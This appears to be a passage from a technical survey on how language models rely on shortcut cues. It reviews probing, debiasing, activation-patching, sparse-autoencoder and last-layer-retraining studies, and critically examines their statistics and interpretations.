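Removing part of speech caused a drop of 32 points in the original INLP experiment, but only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. A new linear probe scored below the majority rate after both of the gentler methods, so they had not left more of the property behind. BERT seems to use part of speech to predict words, but most of the original 32-point drop probably came from losing other information. An estimate of how much a model relies on a shortcut would have the same problem if it came from INLP alone.

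### Debiased models in which the cue is easier to find

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained models to stop relying on a cue, then tested whether the cue had become harder to extract.

The debiasing methods pair the main model with a weaker *bias model* that captures the shortcut. In a *product of experts*, training fits the combined prediction of the two models to the labels:

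$$p_c = \text{softmax}(\log p_b + \log p_m),$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the label probabilities from the bias model and the main model. Suppose there are two labels, the bias model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 because overlap is high, and the main model is undecided. The combined probability is then 0.9. If the pair is an entailment, the gradient on the main model's score is only 0.1, because the bias model has already explained the label. If it is a counterexample, the gradient is 0.9. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the shortcut gets wrong, and makes its predictions alone after training.

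*Debiased focal loss* reweights the training examples instead:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m,$$

where both probabilities are now those of the correct label for example $i$. With $\gamma = 2$, a pair to which the bias model gives 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one to which it gives 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. A third method, confidence regularisation, trains the main model on the predictions of a teacher model, with less weight where the bias model is confident.

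Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT-base with these methods, using five random seeds for each. Some bias models received hand-made overlap features. Others were limited in size (4.4 million parameters) or training data (2,000 MNLI pairs). They then trained linear probes to predict three cues from the final vector passed to the classification head. The cues were lexical overlap and subsequence, as in HANS, and whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negation words. They measured compression, which is higher when a cue is easier to extract.

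These are some of the results on MNLI, with accuracy on the HANS counterexamples to each rule:

| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | | 1.4 | |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | | 1.9 | |
| Fine-tuned normally | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, small bias model | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
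| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Focal loss, small bias model trained first | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, small bias model trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Normal fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still. The average number of bits needed to encode whether a pair has high overlap fell from 0.31 in the normally fine-tuned model to 0.20 in the last debiased model, while accuracy on the counterexamples nearly doubled. For both cues, all eight debiased models had higher compression and higher HANS scores than the normally fine-tuned model. Using these probes to measure reliance on overlap would therefore lead to the conclusion that the most robust models relied on it most.

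This does not contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability in the pretrained model to predict what fine-tuning would do. Compression measured after fine-tuning reflects the result of training, and a cue can remain extractable from a model without determining its answer.

Debiasing raised compression much less for verb tense than for overlap, so it did not simply preserve more information of every kind. Compression for verb tense was 3.05 in pretrained BERT, 2.38 after normal fine-tuning and 2.52 on average after debiasing.

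In one focal-loss setup, overlap and subsequence also became steadily easier to extract as Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4. The weights may explain why. Among the thousand invented training pairs used earlier, 450 high-overlap pairs are entailments and 50 are not. A well-calibrated bias model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 on all 500. With $\gamma = 1$, the two groups each have a total weight of 45, so overlap no longer predicts the label. With $\gamma = 2$, the totals are 4.5 and 40.5, so high overlap predicts "non-entailment" nine times out of ten in the weighted data. Keeping the cue and using it in reverse would then lower the training loss.

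The HANS scores in the table can't be used to detect a reversed shortcut, because they cover only non-entailments. A model that had become more willing to answer "non-entailment" would also improve on them. But reversal can't explain all the results, because the jointly trained focal-loss model with the highest compression used $\gamma = 1$, and product of experts, which has no $\gamma$, raised compression too.

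### Where the pattern fails

The paper also claims that the more robust a debiased model is, the easier its cue is to extract. The evidence for this is much weaker. The table gives the correlation between the improvement on a hard test set and compression, with the number of models in brackets. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset.

| Cue | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 0.757 (6) | −0.257 (7) | 0.289 (7) |
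| Overlap | 0.752 (7) | 0.358 (8) | |
| Subsequence | 0.672 (7) | 0.626 (8) | |

None of the correlations would be significant at the usual 5% level even if the models were independent data points. A correlation would have to exceed 0.811 for six models, 0.754 for seven or 0.707 for eight. The models are not really independent, because they are variants of a few methods.

Debiasing made negation words in MNLI easier for a probe to extract, raising compression from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85. Accuracy on the hard test set was 76.7% after normal fine-tuning and between 75.6% and 77.8% after debiasing, so some of the debiased models were no more robust. On SNLI, two debiased models became more robust while word overlap became harder to extract. Confidence regularisation raised HANS accuracy from 48.4% to 62.0% and lowered compression from 4.6 to 4.2. A focal-loss model reached 55.7% with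 a compression of 4.1.

Debiasing therefore often makes a cue easier to extract, but the size of this increase poorly predicts how much robustness improves. The evidence is much stronger that a model can become more robust without losing the cue, since this holds for all eight debiased models on MNLI overlap.

Mendelson and Belinkov probed only the final representation, so the extra overlap information could have come from layer 12 or any layer below it.

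### Gender in debiased classifiers

Debiasing had less consistent effects on gender. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. It changed the training data in three ways: *scrubbing* deleted first names and gendered words, *subsampling* dropped examples until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, and *oversampling* repeated examples to reach the same balance.

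They then froze each fine-tuned model and retrained only its classification head on the original, unbalanced data. If debiasing had removed the relevant information from the representation, the bias should not return. One measure of bias was the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and how much more often the model correctly recognised its female members than its male ones:

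| Training data | Gender compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias but did not significantly change how easily a probe could extract gender. Retraining the head brought most of the bias back. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Even with RoBERTa frozen from the start, a linear head trained on subsampled data had a bias of only 0.15. The layers below the head supplied gender information, but the head largely determined how much it affected the prediction.

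This is consistent with Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that predictions can improve while the representation keeps the cue. Across models, compression explained about 5% of the variance in this bias measure before the head was retrained and 30% afterwards, so it may be more useful for estimating whether a bias could return than for measuring current reliance on the cue. In this table, though, scrubbing made gender by far the hardest to extract but hardly changed the bias.

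The two papers report conflicting effects of debiasing on the representation. Orgad and colleagues found that scrubbing made gender harder to extract. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped also made gender harder to extract. It reduced compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and the difference in score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 to 2.30. Orgad and colleagues note that the earlier paper studied dataset biases instead of social ones, but they leave the reason for the conflicting results open.

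The methods also differ, and this may matter more than the kind of bias. Scrubbing removes the cue from the training text, while product of experts and focal loss leave the text unchanged and alter how much the model learns from each example. Of the gender methods, oversampling is closest to reweighting, and it doubled gender compression, roughly as Mendelson and Belinkov would predict. A direct test would be to apply focal loss to the biographies or remove high-overlap pairs from MNLI.

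Gender and overlap also responded differently to normal fine-tuning. Gender compression fell from 10.12 in pretrained RoBERTa to 4.12, while overlap compression in BERT rose from 1.9 to 3.2. A single pronoun often reveals gender, so pretrained models already encode it, and fine-tuning can remove some of that information. Detecting overlap requires comparing two sentences, an ability that fine-tuning on NLI may strengthen.

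A model can also use a property without that property causing its bias. For *MultiContrievers* (2024), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues trained retrievers, models that find documents relevant to a question, from 25 versions of BERT. They then removed gender with INLP. Retrieval scores fell by 5 points on questions about women or men and did not change on gender-neutral ones, so the retrievers had used gender. But the performance gap between questions about women and questions about men stayed the same. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that this gap came from the questions or the documents.

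### The angle between two probes

If the presence of a cue doesn't reveal whether a model uses it, perhaps its position relative to the core feature does. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two linear probes at every layer, one for the task label and one for the shortcut's cue, and took the absolute cosine between their weight vectors:

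$$\text{CDRE} = |\cos(w_c, w_s)| = \frac{|w_c^\top w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}.$$

CDRE (correlation-dependent representational entanglement) is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie on the same line. Singh hypothesizes that a shortcut does the most harm when the directions align in the deeper layers.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) and Gemma 3 1B (26 layers). Singh planted one of two cues in short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. Either negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case, or positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third experiment used word overlap in MNLI. In all three experiments, Singh varied the share of training examples that followed the shortcut.

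As the share of capitalised and lower-case reviews rose from 0% to 99%, accuracy on clean reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma. When 99% of MNLI pairs followed the overlap shortcut, Llama scored 95.8% on pairs where the shortcut held and 81.1% on a balanced set, a robustness gap of 14.7 points. Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3% respectively.

Singh treats the speaker prefix as a negative control. Probes identified it almost perfectly, but its CDRE was lower than for capitalisation, and Gemma still got 84.2% of clean reviews right at 99%. This fits the hypothesis for Gemma, but for Llama the speaker prefix produced a gap of 30 points, about twice the gap for word overlap. The plotted CDRE values for these two shortcuts were similar in Llama's deeper layers, roughly 0.09 to 0.15, so CDRE did not predict which would do more harm.

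The angle between probes can fail to show that a model relies on a cue. Suppose one coordinate of the representation holds the cue $s$ and another holds the core feature $c$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and the classification head computes $z = 3s + c$. The probes for $s$ and $c$ would point along different axes, so CDRE would be 0. But the sign of $z$ always follows $s$, so the model is wrong on every counterexample. CDRE misses this reliance because it does not include the head's weights.

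Low values are also hard to interpret because the SST-2 probes had only 100 examples for training and testing combined. A logistic-regression probe that starts from zero learns a weighted sum of its training vectors, so its direction lies in a space of at most 100 dimensions. Two unrelated random directions in a 100-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.08. The speaker-prefix values are not far above that, while the capitalisation values are more clearly above it, at about 0.26 to 0.34 in the deeper layers.

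Singh then used the measure in training. The loss became $L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{CDRE}}$, where the second term penalises correlation between the last layer's projections onto the two probe directions. These are the accuracies on clean reviews or balanced MNLI pairs, for models trained at 99%:

| Shortcut | Model | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
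| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

For capitalisation, the penalty also reduced final CDRE from 0.28 to 0.07 in Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 in Gemma. If the accuracy gains are real, they are the best evidence that the angle matters, because they come from changing it. But all four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which is unlikely to happen by chance across six separately trained pairs of models. The penalty relies on probes trained on a balanced pool of labelled examples, which normal training did not have, so part of any improvement could come from the extra data.

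According to the method section, every run used one random seed. An appendix shows curves for three more seeds, but these are labelled "illustrative" in the plots. BERT's HANS scores varied so much between runs that one seed is not enough to establish a 10-point effect.

The baselines also changed between experiments. Llama trained at 99% capitalisation scored 49.0% on clean reviews in the first set of runs and 69.6% in the penalty runs. The first set used 2,000 training examples, about 20 of them without the cue, while the penalty runs used 10,000, about 100 of them without it. The 20.6-point difference is twice the gain from the penalty, so adding ordinary training data may have reduced Llama's reliance on capitalisation more than changing the angle did.

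## Interventions on attention heads and other components

Erasing a property from a whole layer can show that a model uses it there, but not which attention heads or MLPs are responsible. To identify these components, researchers alter one at a time and measure how much the model's answer changes.

### Logit difference and path patching

GPT-2 scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final vector with that token's row of the unembedding matrix $W_U$. These scores are the logits. In the actor-name experiments of Eshuijs and colleagues, the prompt defined "A" as negative and "B" as positive, so the prediction depends only on the logit difference

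$$\text{LD}(z) = z \cdot (W_U[A] - W_U[B]),$$

where $z$ is the final vector at the last token. A value above zero means "negative". Because the final vector is a sum of contributions, one can also put a single head's output in place of $z$ and find out how strongly that head pushes the answer towards either label. This leaves out the final layer normalisation.

The logit difference of a head's output doesn't explain why the head pushes the way it does. Ordinary patching is also ambiguous, because a replaced activation can affect everything after it. Path patching restricts which later components receive the replacement:

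1. Run the model on a review with the planted name and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name and store the activations.
3. Run the first review again, but pass one component's stored activation to a chosen receiver, such as the final sum or a particular head. The change in logit difference is the effect along that path.

Suppose a positive review contains the name associated with negative reviews. The logit difference (negative minus positive) is 0.8, so the model misclassifies the review. With a neutral name, the difference is −1.0. A late head contributes 1.2 to the difference with the original name and 0.1 with the neutral name. Replacing the 1.2 with 0.1 in the final sum, while leaving the other contributions unchanged, gives 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, which corrects the answer.

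An early MLP might affect the logit difference only through the late head. If the MLP's own contribution to the final sum is the same for both names, patching the path from it directly to the output changes nothing. But if the late head receives the MLP's neutral-name output, the head's contribution might fall from 1.2 to 0.4, and the logit difference from 0.8 to 0.

### A name in 72 reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 film reviews, cut to two sentences each and split equally between positive and negative. In their main setting, 72 of these contained a planted name, or about 0.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.03%, which is a misprint.) They then tested each review with its original actor and with each of the two planted names. The accuracies are averages over four models, each trained with a different pair of names:

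| | Name that went with positive reviews | Original actor | Name that went with negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Replacing the original actor with the misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. The robustness gap against the counterexamples was larger, at 48 points, because a planted name also raised accuracy when it agreed with the label.

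The paper's results for individual models make it possible to work out how the effect depends on frequency. This table gives the loss of accuracy on negative reviews, in points, when the name that went with positive reviews replaces the original actor:

| Share of training reviews with a planted name | Morgan Freeman | Meryl Streep | Tom Hanks | Cate Blanchett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −1.3 | −2.1 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
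| 0.03% | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 15.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| 0.3% | 24.1 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 29.6 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 67.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |

At 1%, the models got only 1% to 7% of these counterexamples right. At 0.1%, two of the names already lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and the other two barely lowered it. Each result comes from a single model, so some of the variation is probably chance. The names also belong to real people, so GPT-2 may already have associated Cate Blanchett's name with praise. Two or three planted reviews can hardly explain the 5.5-point loss for her name.

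Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the *purity* of the cue, the share of a name's appearances that match its usual label. When each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and 80% of those appearances matched, misleading names still lowered performance by 4 points. This figure is an average across names, and some names had little effect at this frequency even at full purity, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular name.

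### From the name to the label

To trace the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues took 200 positive reviews containing the name associated with negative reviews and patched each component of one fine-tuned GPT-2 model. The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2) had by far the largest direct effect on the logit difference, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6, and the paper calls these three the label heads. No MLP had a notable direct effect. Head 11.2 also attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed the prediction harder towards "negative".

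Eshuijs and colleagues next tested what the label heads depend on. An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, and its values determine what it copies. When they patched earlier components only through the label heads' values, the MLP in layer 0 had the largest effect, and several later MLPs had smaller ones. Patching through the keys gave nearly the same result. They conclude that MLPs at the name's position retrieve features of the named person, and that the label heads carry these to the last token, where they shift the prediction towards one label. Since no position receives information from later ones, what the heads copy from the name can't reflect the text after it.

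A circuit found this way should be able to reproduce the shortcut by itself. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore ran reviews with a neutral name and inserted the planted name's activations only along the path from the layer-0 MLP to the label heads and from there to the output:

| | Neutral name | Neutral name, with the circuit patched in | Planted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 83.1% | 72.1% | 63.5% |
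| Negative reviews | 72.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% |

The circuit restored 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. The rest must depend on parts of the model outside the circuit, and the later MLPs are obvious candidates because the test excluded them.

Layers 0, 10 and 11 all carry the shortcut, in the sense that the output depends on the cue at each of them. At layer 0 the model distinguishes this name from other names, and at layers 10 and 11 that difference affects the predicted label. Interrupting this path at either end weakens the shortcut.

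The early location is less surprising than the late one. The two versions of a review differ only in the name, so every difference between the runs starts at the name's embedding, and the layer-0 MLP is the first MLP to process it. That MLP would probably register as important even if it only identified the name, as it may have done before fine-tuning. Attention could have moved the information to the last token in any layer, so the finding that it does so near the output is more informative. This finding also fits the probing results on BERT-large, where the label became decodable only in the last few layers.

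Neither location shows where fine-tuning changed the weights. Fine-tuning might have changed the early MLP so that it marks this name as special, changed the label heads so that they turn existing features of the name into a label, or both. Distinguishing these possibilities would require swapping components between the pretrained and fine-tuned models, but the patching experiments swapped activations only between inputs.

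The layers were also more consistent across models than the individual heads. In models trained with other names or frequencies, the three strongest heads always came from layers 9 to 11, but the heads themselves often differed. They were 10.10, 11.4 and 11.6 in one model, and 11.2, 9.8 and 11.3 in another. When the planted name was rarer, the effect spread over more components, and the strongest head no longer responded differently to planted and random names.

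### Switching off the label heads

If the label heads mostly pass on the name, a model should do better on counterexamples without them. Eshuijs and colleagues switched them off and tested the model again:

| Reviews | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, misleading name | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative, misleading name | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Positive, original actor | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Negative, original actor | 72.5% | 73.1% |
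| Positive, name that agrees | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Negative, name that agrees | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The average drop in accuracy from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. Accuracy in the last two rows fell because the model could no longer use the name to get those reviews right.

The remaining 6-point drop is uneven. The misleading name now causes a drop of less than 1 point on positive reviews but still causes one of 11 points on negative reviews. A model may use different heads for different names. With another pair of names, the three strongest heads for the positive name (11.1, 10.6 and 11.2) included none of the three strongest for the negative name (10.10, 10.0 and 11.6). Someone who searched with only one of the names could therefore leave much of the shortcut in place.

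Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for ones that have been switched off. Little could compensate in the GPT-2 test, since only one MLP follows the heads in layer 11. The same test on a head in the lower half of a deep network would be harder to interpret.

The paper also turns the result into a method for finding unknown cues, head-based token attribution. For each token $i$, it adds up, over the heads $h$ that push the label most, how much attention the last token pays to $i$ and what label information the head would copy from there:

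$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{h} A^{h}_{i}\,\text{LD}(x_i W^{h}_{VO}).$$

Here $A^h_i$ is the attention weight, $x_i$ is the vector at token $i$ before the head's layer, and $W^h_{VO}$ is the matrix through which the head copies it. In a review without a planted name, the "10" in the rating "4/10" scored highest, a shortcut that occurs naturally in film reviews. The method can mislead when a token's vector contains information from earlier words. For example, a full stop may score highly because its vector summarises the sentence before it.

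These methods are better suited to an actor's name than to word overlap, because a name occupies known positions, while overlap is spread over two sentences and has no single position to patch. The circuit for a name starts with an MLP that processes the name by itself. A circuit for overlap would need attention much earlier to compare the sentences, and these experiments don't show in which layer that would happen.

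### Gender bias in pretrained GPT-2

These patching methods build on experiments with a bias that fine-tuning did not cause. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender stereotypes in pretrained GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4%, a *he*-to-*she* ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The *total effect* is the relative change in the ratio, here about 93. The *indirect effect* of a component is the relative change when the prompt still contains "nurse" but only that component is set to the value it would have had for "man".

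The largest indirect effects for individual neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer, with another small rise in the middle layers. For attention heads, the largest effects were in the middle layers. Changing just ten of the 144 heads in the 12-layer model was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six of those ten were in layers 4 and 5.

Here again, a single bias has both an early and a later location, but the two experiments differed in more than the component they changed. Vig and colleagues changed neurons at the position of the profession word, where replacing the embedding comes close to replacing the word itself. In the attention experiment, they changed attention from a pronoun in longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The heads with the strongest effects in that experiment help determine whom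 the pronoun refers to.

A model may resolve pronouns and choose labels at different depths, whatever the origin of the bias. Comparing layers 4 and 5 with the label heads in layers 9 to 11 therefore does not establish that shortcuts from fine-tuning sit later than biases from pretraining.

### Removing features instead of heads

A head often does several jobs, so switching it off can remove more than the shortcut. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used smaller units. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as

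$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where the $v_i$ are fixed directions, $b$ is a constant, most of the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Each direction is called a feature, and people can often work out what it represents from the texts that activate it.

Marks and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on Pythia's representations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. The data contained no counterexamples, so no method that reweights or adds weight to exceptions could have helped. Their procedure, SHIFT, uses human judgement instead:

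1. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

Running the model once per feature would take too long, so the first step uses gradients. If $m$ is the loss and $a$ is a feature's current activation, the simplest estimate is

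$$m(a=0) - m(a) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that combines the gradient at ten points between $a$ and zero. It selected 67 features, and they judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender accuracy" scores the answers as if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman", so 50% is ideal. With equal groups, the robustness gap against the counterexamples is twice the distance from 50%:

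| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 74.8 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 46.4 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 8.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 8.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 4.0 |
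| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | −1.2 |

The original classifier correctly classified 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT removed most of that difference without using any balanced labels, and did as well as choosing features with such labels. When Marks and colleagues tried neurons instead of features, they could interpret almost none of the neurons, and even choosing them with balanced labels left an accuracy gap of 46 points.

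Retraining on the biased data improved the classifier because SHIFT keeps the gender features at zero during retraining, which leaves the classifier little to associate with the label except the profession. When Orgad and colleagues retrained a debiased model's head on unbalanced data, most of the gender bias came back, because their debiased representation still contained gender information.

SHIFT removes features wherever they occur in the circuit, rather than targeting a particular layer. The features came from pretraining, because only the linear classifier was trained on the biographies. That training added the link from gender to the label.

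The part the autoencoders missed, $\varepsilon(x)$, made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can inspect it for traces of gender. Better autoencoders recover some of it. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), autoencoders specialised for the task raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, they led the ordinary autoencoders by only half a point (89.5% against 89.0%), so retraining made up for most of what the ordinary ones missed.

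Later work mostly treats the procedure as a test of the autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the human judgement and scored each autoencoder by

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that removing features achieves. On the figures from Marks and colleagues, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and the 55 neurons would score 0.44. *SAEBench* (2025) includes the same kind of test in a wider benchmark and adds product reviews to the biographies. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a faster way of finding the circuit matches SHIFT's accuracy with fewer features, and that it saves the most time on large models.

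### Shortcut heads in larger models

Two 2026 studies of models with billions of parameters found attention that favours a wrong answer, though neither study planted a correlation in fine-tuning data. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right continuation in only 45% to 58% of cases, even though adding the negation shifted their scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

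The researchers then disabled attention from a chosen layer to the output by letting the last token attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These are best-case results because the researchers picked the best starting layer on the same prompts. In all six models, that layer was in the upper half of the network. In Llama, which has 32 layers, disabling attention around layer 14 damaged the handling of negation, while disabling it around layer 17 improved the answers, so the useful computation and the shortcut were only about three layers apart.

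Checkpoints of another model, OLMo-2, suggest that this shortcut forms early in pretraining, so finding a shortcut in the later layers is not by itself evidence that fine-tuning put it there.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies models that give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of these changed answers across four kinds of hint, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The effect was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, so a small circuit may not be typical of larger models.

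To test whether assistant training had built this behaviour into the heads, they copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the trained assistant, which still followed hints about as often as before. They also fine-tuned pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples, and patching the same eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out reliance on a cue that never appears in the fine-tuning data. The comparison is imperfect because the lightly tuned models also answered fewer questions correctly without a hint (48% to 54%, against 73%).

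A final stage of reinforcement learning made Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which have 32 layers each, more susceptible to hints. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the versions from before and after this stage in six middle layers (10 to 15 in Tulu, 12 to 17 in OLMo), without changing any weights. This moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. Swapping patterns in twenty random sets of six other layers moved each model less than 30% of the way, but only after the researchers had excluded the layers with the most important heads. In Tulu, earlier random sets that happened to include layer 17 had moved it 63% to 74% of the way, so the change can't be attributed to the middle layers alone.

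Weakening the attention to a hint also reduces the benefit of correct hints. In Gemma-2-2b, reducing this attention to a tenth removed 75% of the wrong answers that misleading hints had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct hints had added. The same heads respond to both kinds of hint. This problem doesn't arise with actors' names, which are never evidence about whether a review is positive, so the label heads could be removed without much loss.

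## Freezing, retraining and comparing layers

Patching a component or switching it off tests a model after training. Researchers can also vary the training itself by freezing some layers, retraining others, or giving different layers different data. If retraining one layer restores accuracy on counterexamples, that layer carries the shortcut in the sense that changing it removes the model's reliance on the shortcut. Retraining only the classification head takes the least compute.

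### A new head on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed this procedure:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the biased data as usual.
2. Discard the head, freeze everything below it, and compute the final representation of each example in a held-out set.
3. Balance that set by keeping every example from the smallest group (each group is one combination of cue and label) and drawing equally many from the others.
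4. Train a new head from scratch on the balanced set, using logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

They repeat the last two steps on ten random subsets and average the resulting heads.

The earlier logistic-regression example shows why balance matters. The first training step moved the shortcut's weight by an amount proportional to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the rate at which the shortcut agrees with the label. On balanced data $p$ is ½, so the first step leaves the weight at zero. Later steps also leave it at zero if the core feature always agrees with the label.

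The balanced set can be small, but someone has to label examples for both the task and the cue. The smallest of MNLI's six groups, entailments with a negation word, has 613 held-out examples, so each balanced subset has 6 × 613 = 3,678 examples, under 2% of the size of the training set.

Kirichenko and colleagues also used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or neutral. The cue is a mention of any of eight identities, such as "female", "black" or "Muslim", which appear more often in toxic comments. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with group DRO for comparison. Group DRO, introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs cue labels for all the training data.

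| | MNLI: worst group | MNLI: average | CivilComments: worst group | CivilComments: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| New head on balanced data | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

A new head did as well as group DRO on the worst group in CivilComments and achieved about three quarters of group DRO's improvement on MNLI. Average accuracy on CivilComments fell by five points, probably because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, and the cue usually helps on that data.

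### What the new head had to work with

A linear head can only reweight what the final representation contains. If a new head raises worst-group accuracy, the frozen layers must already have supplied information about the core feature, and the old head must have given it too little weight relative to the cue. BERT had still learned the task despite being fine-tuned on biased data.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether this information came from pretraining or fine-tuning. They trained new heads on frozen models before and after normal fine-tuning on MNLI. One head predicted the NLI label, and another predicted whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. These are the worst-group accuracies:

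| What the head predicts | BERT-base | BERT-large | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI label, before fine-tuning | 37.4% | 34.4% | 58.5% | 61.8% |
| NLI label, after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Negation cue, before fine-tuning | 69.9% | 57.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% |
| Negation cue, after fine-tuning | 83.6% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |

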